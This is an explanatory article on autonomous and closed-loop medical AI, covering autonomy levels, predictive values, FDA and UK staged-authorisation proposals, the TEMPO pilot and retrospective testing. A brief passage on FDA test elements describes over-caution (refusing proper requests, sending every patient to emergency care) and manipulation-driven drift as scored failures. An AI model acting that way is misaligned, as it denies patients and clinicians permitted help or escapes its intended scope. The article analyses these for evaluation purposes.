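# Autonomous and closed-loop AI diagnosis: trials, limited rollout and staged evaluation before wider clinical use

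## What it means for AI to diagnose or treat without human review

Autonomous medical AI is software whose clinical decisions take effect without a clinician reviewing the case first. The decision can be a diagnosis, a prescription or a change of dose. For example, a program is autonomous if it reads a photograph of a diabetic patient's retina and reports on the spot whether the patient needs an eye specialist, without an eye doctor looking at the picture first. Assistive AI gives its output to a clinician, who reviews it and decides, as when a program circles a possible tumour on a scan for a radiologist.

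In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char add a legal condition to this definition: the company that created the system assumes medical liability for its decisions. Their article appears on the website of Digital Diagnostics, which sells a retinal system of this kind. Health-care leaders who met in Washington in November 2025 still considered liability for autonomous decisions unresolved.

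### Levels of autonomy

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products, hosted that meeting. Its February 2026 report on the workshop ranks medical AI by how much human oversight remains. Its example is prescribing for high blood pressure, which affects nearly half of US adults and is under control in only about a quarter of patients.

| Level | How a blood-pressure prescription changes |
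|---|---|
| No AI | The clinician works without AI support |
| 1. Assistive | A device displays blood-pressure trends; the clinician reviews them and decides whether to adjust the medicine |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI analyses readings and recommends an adjustment, or escalates out-of-range values; a clinician must approve |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | The AI tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm; clinicians intervene only if a safety threshold is crossed |
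| 4. Full autonomy | The AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight |

The most important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, a clinician must agree before anything reaches the patient, but at Level 3 the patient changes the dose first and usually no one reviews it. Calling Level 3 "supervised" therefore slightly overstates the oversight. The clinician sees only patients who trigger an alarm, so a mistake that leaves blood pressure looking normal, such as a drug that is wrong for the patient's kidneys, could go unnoticed for months. Supervised deployment, a common step in testing, is stricter because a clinician watches the AI at work or approves each decision before it takes effect.

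Most existing products, and most of the evidence, are at Level 1 or 2. PHTI cites randomised trials in which these tools improved adherence to guidelines and modestly lowered blood pressure, and treats the results as building support for Levels 3 and 4. That inference needs some caution because clinicians kept the final say in those trials, so the results reflect the combined work of clinician and software. For Level 3, PHTI cites a pilot of autonomous coaching that had no comparison group and gave lifestyle guidance rather than drugs.

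PHTI called Level 4 hypothetical because no prescribing product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked without oversight. Then, in October 2026, Utah let a company called Nolla Health use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes only certain state rules for the company, for twelve months, and does not endorse the technology.

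The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the same vocabulary differently. Its *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes that US doctors use to report their services, defines three levels of autonomous software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician must accept or reject it. At Level II, the software acts unless a physician uses a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for instance after an alert. At Level III, it acts automatically and continues until a physician intervenes. A product at the AMA's Level I would be only semi-autonomous on PHTI's ladder, so a claim that a product is "autonomous" means little unless one knows which scale it uses.

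### Who decides, when a human looks, and what can be undone

A single autonomy level also combines several facts into one number. For this reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy along four separate dimensions, and *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* lists decision authority and oversight in separate columns. It helps anyone planning a test to distinguish between who makes the decision, when a human looks at it, and how far the result can be reversed.

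A doctor who must approve every recommendation formally makes the decision, but a doctor with ten seconds per case and no view of the underlying data is mostly passing on the software's decision. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) says that "human in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Meaningful oversight depends on whether the clinician has the time, information and authority to overrule the system, and many current implementations do not consistently provide all three.

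The timing of review determines whom it protects. A clinician who reviews a decision before it takes effect can protect the patient from an error, and one who watches during treatment can interrupt it. Later review can't prevent the first wrong dose, although it may shorten the harm and will help later patients. In Utah's acne pilot, the timing changes while the AI's task stays the same. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before they go to a pharmacy, review the next 400 afterwards in weekly batches, and then review at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Most patients in this last phase may therefore never have a doctor look at their case.

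Some actions are easier to reverse than others. The acne pilot permits only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, so a patient who develops a rash can usually stop using them. Insulin cannot be removed once it is injected, though sugar can counteract it. In gallbladder surgery, a surgeon cannot undo a cut to the bile duct, and *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* therefore calls for stronger evidence the closer an AI's output comes to an irreversible surgical act. Diagnostic errors also vary in how easily they can be corrected. The specialist who examines the patient after a screening test will usually catch a false alarm, but a false all-clear sends the patient home, and the error may stay hidden until the next screening or until symptoms appear.

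Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FDA's August 2026 paper, describes a grid that classifies software by what it does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. An AI that acts alone on a minor matter can therefore carry less risk than one that only gives advice on a serious matter.

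### Open and closed loops

Reading one retinal scan is an open-loop task. The camera takes a picture, the software classifies it, and the patient gets a result. The software receives no later measurements, even if the patient's sight worsens the following month.

Insulin adjustment is the standard example of a closed loop. The system measures blood glucose, changes the insulin dose, then measures the effect and adjusts again, many times a day. PHTI's Level 3 blood-pressure example works the same way but more slowly, with each new reading used to adjust the dose.

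Feedback lets such a system correct some errors. If a dose is slightly too small, glucose stays high, the next reading shows this, and the system gives more. But feedback doesn't protect the patient when the measurement is wrong. Suppose a controller aims for 110 mg/dL and its sensor reads 40 too high. The controller will give insulin until the sensor shows 110, when the patient's true glucose is 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. Every adjustment will look correct in the log. Delay can also cause errors, because insulin takes hours to work fully and a controller that doses again too soon will stack one dose on another.

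Closed-loop treatment also limits what testers can learn from old records. A retinal photograph is the same whoever reads it, so researchers can run new software on a stored collection and score the answers. But a noon glucose reading reflects the dose given at eleven. If the AI would have chosen another dose, the record doesn't show what the reading would have been, and testers need a simulated or real patient to find out. They also have to judge the course of treatment rather than a single decision. Under the AMA's guidance for its Level III, physicians should typically review performance over multiple interventions to see whether treatment is meeting its goals.

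### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

Researchers score a diagnostic system by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the best available determination of whether each patient has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears.

Both figures start from the truth about the patient, which is exactly what the patient and the doctor lack. They have only the result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who really do not. These depend on the system and also on prevalence, meaning how common the disease is among the people tested:

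positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and give it 1,000 patients from each of two populations.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Missed | 20 | 2 |
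| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Correctly cleared | 720 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 720 of 740, or 97% | 882 of 884, or 99.8% |

The same software gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients in both columns, but a positive result is right about 69% of the time in one population and about 16% in the other. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, and in the second population a program that called everyone healthy would be 98% accurate.

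This matters whenever an AI moves to a new population, for instance from a specialist clinic, where doctors have already selected likely cases, to a pharmacy or a phone app open to anyone. With assistive AI, a clinician who knows that the disease is rare in this group may discount a positive result. An autonomous system makes no such adjustment unless its designers build one in, and if it also prescribes, 98 of the 116 people it treats in the second column do not have the disease. Developers may well begin with low-risk patients and expand to sicker ones, in which case the number of missed cases per 1,000 rises from 2 to 20 even though the software has not changed.

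The example also favors the software by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed, when in practice both can change. Early disease is harder to see than advanced disease, and different cameras produce different pictures. Developers can raise one figure at the expense of the other by moving the threshold at which the system flags a patient, but the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does where the system is used.

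### Why accuracy on past cases does not settle safety

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a retinal system in Thailand that had matched specialists in a large study of past cases. In the field, poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. The algorithm did not cause these problems. A study that scores only stored images cannot count the patients whose images the system would have rejected.

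Models also score lower on tasks that are closer to clinical practice. The Digital Medicine Society reports that models scoring 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge score 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks and 40 to 50% on patient-safety evaluations. These are different tests, so the figures do not measure a decline in one skill. The society also cautions that many systems in the literature are no longer in use. Newer models may well do better, but they would still need testing on the decisions they will make.

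A correct output also does not guarantee a healthier patient. According to the gallbladder paper, software that recognises anatomy accurately during surgery will not necessarily prevent bile duct injuries. Major injuries are rare, so showing a reduction will probably take comparative studies across many hospitals with long follow-up. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, finds that writers often cite studies of very different reach as though they all supported the same claim about clinical use.

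### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine already moves new drugs from the laboratory to the public in steps. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* defines four phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small group to find a safe dose range and identify side effects. Phase II evaluates effectiveness in a larger group, Phase III compares the drug with standard treatment in large groups, and Phase IV follows it after approval. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) apply the same sequence to AI. Developers build and score the algorithm (Phase 0), set its thresholds and test its usability (Phase 1), try it with its intended users in medical settings (Phase 2), run a clinical trial (Phase 3) and then monitor it for drift, a change in performance over time (Phase 4).

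The mapping is useful because it puts the phases in order, and in one respect software is easier to test than a drug. Researchers can run software on live patient data while hiding its output from the people giving care, which is called silent deployment, but they cannot observe a drug's effects in a patient who has not taken it. However, software changes after its trial, while a pill's chemistry does not, and Park and colleagues concede that an adaptive system may need to repeat several phases at once. PHTI's workshop participants doubted that anyone could run a randomised trial for every version of a model.

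An AI's effect also usually depends more on its setting than a drug's does. Park and colleagues attribute this to the user, because they were considering tools that inform a clinician's decision. They recommend comparing clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who don't. Autonomous AI removes that clinician, so the natural comparison is between the AI and the care patients would otherwise receive. The setting still matters, as the nurses in Thailand found.

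The last difference is that software can spread faster than a drug. Use of a new drug grows as doctors come to prescribe it, so its early harms affect relatively few people. A software update can reach every clinic overnight, with any fault repeated in every copy. The maker can withdraw the update just as fast, but only after someone notices the fault.

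## The stages regulators have proposed

Most regulators of medical devices, which include medical AI, decide once whether to authorise a product, before it goes on sale. In 2026 the FDA and a commission advising the UK government each described ways to spread that decision over several steps, but neither scheme has become policy. The FDA has also started a pilot that lets some products reach patients before they are authorised, so that their use can provide the evidence for authorisation.

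### How medical AI reaches the market now

In the United States, most devices that need FDA review come to market through a 510(k) submission. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale, and usually does not have to run a new clinical trial. A new type of product has no predicate, but the manufacturer can make a De Novo request if the product's risk is low or moderate. The FDA then judges the product on its own evidence and sets the controls that later products of the same type must meet. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

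In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorise the first retinal reader that works without a clinician's interpretation, and competitors could then cite that device as their predicate. Each route ends in a single decision about a defined use, so a company that wants its product to treat sicker patients or act with less supervision normally has to file again.

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that none of them used generative AI, the kind that composes text or images. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a post by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites UpDoc, which uses a language model and received FDA 510(k) clearance in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, with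 a clinician supervising. The two accounts may differ only on whether a product counts as generative when its clinical decisions follow fixed rules.

In the European Union a device needs a CE mark, and the process for getting one depends on the device's risk class. Manufacturers can mostly certify Class I products themselves. Classes IIa, IIb and III need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation approved for this work by a national authority. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Under a separate rule for closed loops, a treatment device with a built-in diagnostic function is Class III if that function largely determines how the device manages the patient.

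The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, but the Act does not require a clinician to approve each decision, so an autonomous system could probably comply if someone can monitor its performance and switch it off. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices on August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones that date to August 2, 2028.

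### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper sets no policy. The FDA says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

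Generative AI is hard to review through the existing routes because users can type anything into it and the same question can produce different answers. A system that reads retinal images takes one kind of picture and returns one of a few results, so testers can cover its whole task with a large enough collection of pictures. They can't test every conversation a patient might have with a chatbot. The product can also change after release, when its maker edits the model's instructions or another company updates the underlying model.

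The FDA's first proposal is a way to rank risk. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions along one axis. At the low end, software gives information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke, without pointing to any action. At the second position, the information directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. At the third, software takes the action itself under a professional's supervision, and at the high end it acts fully autonomously. The FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as an action, so an autonomous image reader belongs at the high end even if it never prescribes anything.

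The other axis is the potential harm from relying on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to change a long-acting insulin dose, ranks high even though the software only gives information. Among actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a stroke patient on a thrombolytic, a clot-dissolving drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

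Companies could not move a product down the scale by rewording its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation, for example, would not make it less directive. The FDA would judge a chatbot on realistic conversations, because a conversation that starts with general information can end with the chatbot telling the patient what to do. The agency is considering a higher rank for software that patients use themselves, because they are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer. It also asks whether the same applies to generalists using a tool in a specialist's field.

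Measurements may also move to a higher level, even when they don't direct any action, because users often cannot check them. This makes sense for closed loops, where a false sensor reading leads directly to wrong doses.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device-regulation specialist compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard that manufacturers already use to rate the probability and severity of harm. As software becomes more independent, fewer people can catch its errors, so each error is more likely to reach a patient. But the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. Neither axis measures that, so a product's place on the grid doesn't show how safe it is. The omission is reasonable if the grid is meant for deciding how much testing a product needs, because no one knows the product's error rate at that point.

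The grid also lacks the detail a company would need to plan a study. Covington notes that the FDA does not say what evidence each region would require, how the regions correspond to existing device classes, or which generative products count as medical devices.

### Benchmarks for a device

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to evidence before release. Doctors pass exams and then practise under supervision, although no exam covers every patient they will meet. The agency would test a generative device in a similar order, and it cites recent proposals to license AI as clinicians are licensed. Testing would begin with benchmarking, in which the device works through standard sets of cases without involving patients. The FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, because a model's score on a medical exam is weak evidence of how a product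 with its own instructions, data sources and limits will perform.

Innolitics lists the ten elements that the FDA proposes.

| Element | What testers would examine |
|---|---|
| **Safety** | |
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | How quickly the device escalates as a case develops; false reassurance; too much or too little escalation |
| Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift in long conversations; refusing proper requests also counts as failure |
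| Calibration and deferral | False confidence where evidence is contested or out of date |
| **Clinical proficiency** | |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, contraindications, special patient groups |
| Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, completeness of the possible diagnoses, settling on one too early |
| Quantitative analysis | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
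| Communication | Whether patients understand; empathy; coercive wording; encouraging over-reliance |
| **Generalisability** | |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, information in a different order |
| Performance across groups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| **Agentic devices only** | |
| Agentic competence | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, stopping for a human before an irreversible act |

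"Agentic" devices plan and carry out multi-step tasks, often using other software as tools. The FDA would choose which of the ten elements to apply based on a device's intended use and risk, so few devices would be subject to all ten.

The first two elements penalise too much caution as well as too little. A triage chatbot that sent every patient to an emergency department would get a perfect score on a test that counted only missed emergencies, but it would fill the department with people who did not need to be there. Scoring both kinds of error makes it harder for a developer to pass by reducing one at the expense of the other.

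The developer would set its methods and passing scores before testing, and the experts who grade the answers would be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, most models may already score near the top, and the cases may not resemble the patients who will use the device. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether qualified outside bodies could keep hidden test sets or run some of the assessments. It also asks how developers should account for differences between the simulated patients used in testing and real ones.

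Lenz considers an earlier step missing. A manufacturer normally derives its pass marks from a written specification of what the product must do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose outputs vary. For example, a requirement to "recognise emergencies" cannot be tested until someone decides which emergencies count and how many misses are acceptable. Standard benchmarks would help only if their designers had settled those questions well.

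### Five forms of clinical confirmation

High benchmark scores may not carry over to real clinics, so the second part of the FDA's approach is clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five forms in order of increasing rigour:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, developers run the device on inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where real ones are scarce.
2. In shadow deployment, another name for silent deployment, clinicians do not see the device's output.
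3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors present the device with scripted illnesses.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's handling of real cases, with or without knowing which answers came from the device.
5. In a prospective study, researchers recruit patients and follow what happens to them, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The FDA says a device might not always need a prospective study. For software that only informs a clinician, the earlier forms may be enough. They are weaker evidence for software that chooses treatment, because they cannot show how patients would have responded to the AI's doses. Clinicians can usefully judge whether the AI's choice looks reasonable, but a reasonable-looking series of doses may still produce poor control. For a closed-loop system, a prospective study is the only one of the five that observes real patients responding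 to the AI's treatment over time. The FDA has not said where on its grid such a study would become compulsory.

The agency has also left the choice of comparator open. When a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. A device could fail the first comparison and pass the second, since a panel that confers will usually outperform a typical doctor working alone. The agency also raises a third option, the care patients would get without the device, which may be a delayed specialist appointment or nothing at all. This comparison suits autonomous AI best, but it sets the lowest bar where care is poorest, and a device that passes there could then spread to places with good doctors. The choice of comparator should probably depend on where the company is allowed to sell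 the device.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

In the paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely once it is on the market. The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any major change, independent clinicians could review samples of real cases, and statistical checks could detect drift. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and who would evaluate them.

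Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a premarket study measures one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to the makers of such devices, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its point about changing software is sound, because a trial of an old version becomes less informative about the current one as the software changes.

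Accepting lighter testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards puts the first patients at risk, because monitoring finds a fault only after it has reached someone. Monitoring can also be slow. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and one in every 1,000 is dangerous, clinicians who review a random 1% of cases would see a dangerous decision about once in ten months, after about 100 patients had been exposed to one. Review works badly for missed cancers, which may take years to appear, and better for errors that are common, show up quickly and do little lasting harm, such as a skin cream that irritates. The answer to the FDA's question therefore depends on where a product falls in the agency's grid, and a product that acts alone on serious conditions is the worst candidate for lighter testing before release.

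Lenz points out that the FDA has made a similar offer before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to follow through. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering ways to control changes to the product, ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before each change. One existing tool is the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission and the FDA agrees to them in advance. That works for changes the manufacturer makes itself, but many companies build on another developer's language model, and that developer may update it without knowing that a medical product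 depends on it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential details with the agency, including commitments to announce updates, for device makers to cite. It acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to do so.

### Comments on the paper

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society counted more than 500 submissions with competing advice (*GenAI*). They came from patients, providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

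Business groups broadly accept the ranking. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" and asks the FDA to refine them. It wants the framework to exclude software that does not meet the legal definition of a device, and warns that poor calibration in either direction could delay useful products or discourage investment.

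Provider groups mainly want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The discussion paper already makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring, with possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, MedTech Dive reports.

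Formal rules could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and issued its main guidance later. The agency authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority to do so. Regulation of generative devices may develop in the same way, with early decisions about individual products shaping written policy.

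### The TEMPO pilot

While that discussion continues, the FDA is already letting a few unauthorised products reach patients through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a payment model in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, makes recurring payments for managing chronic conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits entry to manufacturers based in the United States that have a finished or nearly finished product for a listed condition, such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic musculoskeletal pain or depression. The product must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

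Under TEMPO, the FDA uses enforcement discretion. The law stays the same, but the agency agrees not to enforce parts of it against a participant. Those parts can include authorisation before marketing, the rules for investigational devices, and federal requirements on informed consent and ethics-board review. The FDA decides case by case which requirements not to enforce, and its discretion covers a product only when providers use it within ACCESS.

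In return, the manufacturer collects data on how the device performs in practice. The FDA suggests that applicants send a plan for reducing risks to patients, performance goals for patient outcomes, a statistical analysis plan for those outcomes, and a schedule of interim reports on adverse events and newly discovered risks, for instance every six months. They should also propose a date for seeking ordinary authorisation, because the FDA expects participants to use the pilot's data in a marketing submission.

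Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, became the first participant in the FDA's TEMPO pilot in July 2026. Three more companies had joined by August 21, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. One of them, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with depression or anxiety. Another, Cadence Solutions, helps doctors and nurses adjust medication for adults with Stage 2 hypertension, which begins at about 140/90 mmHg. Both use generative AI. The FDA has not yet evaluated how effective the selected devices are for these uses, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026).

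TEMPO will produce evidence about real patients sooner than a conventional trial would, but the FDA's list of suggested information does not mention a comparison group. Blood pressure varies from day to day, and people who enter a programme because of a high reading tend to have a lower one next time, whatever treatment they receive. A product could meet its performance goal partly for that reason. Regulators will also learn little about full autonomy from the pilot, since every product in it accompanies clinician-supervised care.

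TEMPO's design resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which an authority suspends certain rules for a limited test under agreed conditions. Israel has a sandbox for medical AI, and Utah's prescribing pilots apply the same idea to state law.

### Staged authorisation in the United Kingdom

The UK proposal goes furthest towards making stages part of ordinary regulation. The UK's drug and device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission published its recommendations on September 10, 2026. They do not bind the government, and the MHRA says only that a cross-government response will follow (*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026).

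Under the Commission's plan, the MHRA would first let a limited group of health-care providers that had prepared for a new model use it under close supervision and with extra risk controls. Those providers and the manufacturer would gather evidence of how safely and how well it worked, and the MHRA could then grant fuller authorisation. The Commission compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) presents the plan as a way to give patients early access to promising models while controlling the risk at each step.

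Monitoring would continue for as long as the device was in use. The Commission also wants the public to be able to look up safety information on particular AI devices, including adverse incidents, and wants the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

The analogy with driving fits the first stage well, since an instructor sits beside the learner and can intervene. It fits the next stage less well, because a learner gets a full licence by passing a standard test with an independent examiner, and the Commission's announcement does not describe an equivalent test for AI. Unlike a qualified driver, an AI system can also be changed by a software update, which is presumably why the Commission wants monitoring to continue after full authorisation.

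More than 12,000 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, contributed evidence over the year. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. People who answer an open call for evidence are rarely typical of the population, but the Commission also drew on nationally representative polling, which found broad support for AI in health care on certain conditions. Workshop participants made accuracy their top priority, considered human oversight critical and said that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

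These views are hard to reconcile with autonomous AI. Henrietta Hughes, the Commission's deputy chair, said patients want AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians", and the Royal College of Pharmacy took the same position. Software that prescribes without review replaces a clinician's judgement in that case, however good its safety record. The public might accept a clinician who oversees the whole system without checking each patient, but most people probably picture something different when they ask for human oversight. "Fuller authorisation" could therefore mean use in more hospitals with clinicians still approving every decision.

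### Who decides, and what happens on failure

| Scheme | Who decides on wider use | Main evidence | If the product falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US clearance | FDA, before sale | Equivalence to a predicate, or a De Novo review | The FDA refuses it, or can act against it after sale |
| FDA discussion paper | FDA, perhaps with outside testers | Benchmarks, clinical confirmation, later monitoring | Undecided |
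| TEMPO | FDA, on a later marketing submission | Data from use within ACCESS | The FDA can enforce the suspended rules again |
| UK staged authorisation | MHRA | Safety and performance under supervision | Stronger enforcement powers; thresholds unspecified |

In all four schemes a public regulator makes the final decision, although manufacturers produce much of the evidence. The new proposals differ from current clearance mainly by allowing results from routine use to count towards wider permission.

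The proposals are vaguest about what should happen when a product performs badly. Neither the FDA's discussion paper nor the UK announcement sets an error rate at which a product would have to return to closer supervision. Such a limit is easier to agree before release, and having one would leave less room for dispute later. Once thousands of patients rely on a product and hospitals have reorganised their staff around it, withdrawing it causes harm too, and its maker will have a strong incentive to argue that a bad month was chance.

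### Whether hospitals can do the monitoring

All of the new schemes depend on someone monitoring the AI in use, and many hospitals may not have the staff to do it. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, called this "the real test" of the UK plan. She is less worried about what the MHRA can do than about whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. In the United States, the medical ethicist Kellie Owens told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres such as her own examine their AI tools closely. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

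The Commission proposes giving providers tools to check whether they are ready, and sharing responsibility across the system so that it does not fall on hospitals alone. Sharing responsibility makes sense because no single party has all the relevant information. A manufacturer can see every dose its software recommended at every site but may never learn that a patient went to hospital the following week, while the hospital may know about the admission but not that the same thing is happening at twenty other sites. A readiness check is more limited, because it can show that a hospital lacks a data analyst, but the hospital still has to find and pay for one.

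Starting with prepared providers protects the first patients, but it also makes the AI's record look better than it would elsewhere. Well-staffed hospitals tend to notice wrong recommendations quickly and work around faults, which is harder for a small clinic with one nurse and an unreliable internet connection. If the MHRA relied on that record to allow use everywhere, the AI would reach places where errors are more likely and fewer people can catch them. An intermediate stage in ordinary hospitals and clinics would test how well the AI works there before general release.

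## Tests before the AI affects any patient

Developers can find many of an AI's faults before it influences anyone's care. They usually score it on past cases first, then have people describe symptoms to it, and then run it silently on patients at a working clinic. Each test is more realistic than the last, and a system that does well on one can fail badly on the next.

### Stored cases

In a retrospective evaluation, researchers take cases whose outcome they already know, give the AI only the information that clinicians had at the time, and compare its answers with the reference standard. The result applies to one version of the AI, so they must lock that version, including its instructions, settings and threshold, before they start. This is simple for a retinal reader that a company ships as a fixed file, but harder for a product that depends on another company's language model. *LLMs for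 Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models in July 2026 and reached OpenAI's through the name "chat-latest", which does not specify a fixed model, so anyone who repeats the test under that name may be testing a different one.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) compares three models on patients' questions about breathing problems and calls for each model version to be evaluated separately. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage).

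The test cases should come from hospitals that supplied no training data, because a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. If one hospital treats sicker patients and its X-ray machine leaves a distinctive mark on the film, the mark will predict illness in the training data but not at new hospitals. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which performance fell across hospital systems and apparent accuracy partly reflected where an image came from and how common the disease was there.

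Researchers also need separate results for each kind of patient and disease. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, both models showed promise at sorting people with low back pain but had limited sensitivity for red-flag conditions, the serious causes that a triage tool must not miss. The study used 160 cases, 20 from each of eight diagnostic groups, so a model could miss half the cases in one group and still be right about 94% of the time overall.

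Leakage occurs when test cases, or close copies of them, were in the AI's training data. With images, it can happen when one photograph of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set. With language models, the leaked material is usually published exam questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* raises this concern about a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, in which general-purpose models beat specialised medical products. The general-purpose models train on public data that includes medical exams, and OpenAI, which makes one of them, also created one of the benchmarks. Using private cases, or cases recorded after the model's training ended, reduces the risk of leakage.

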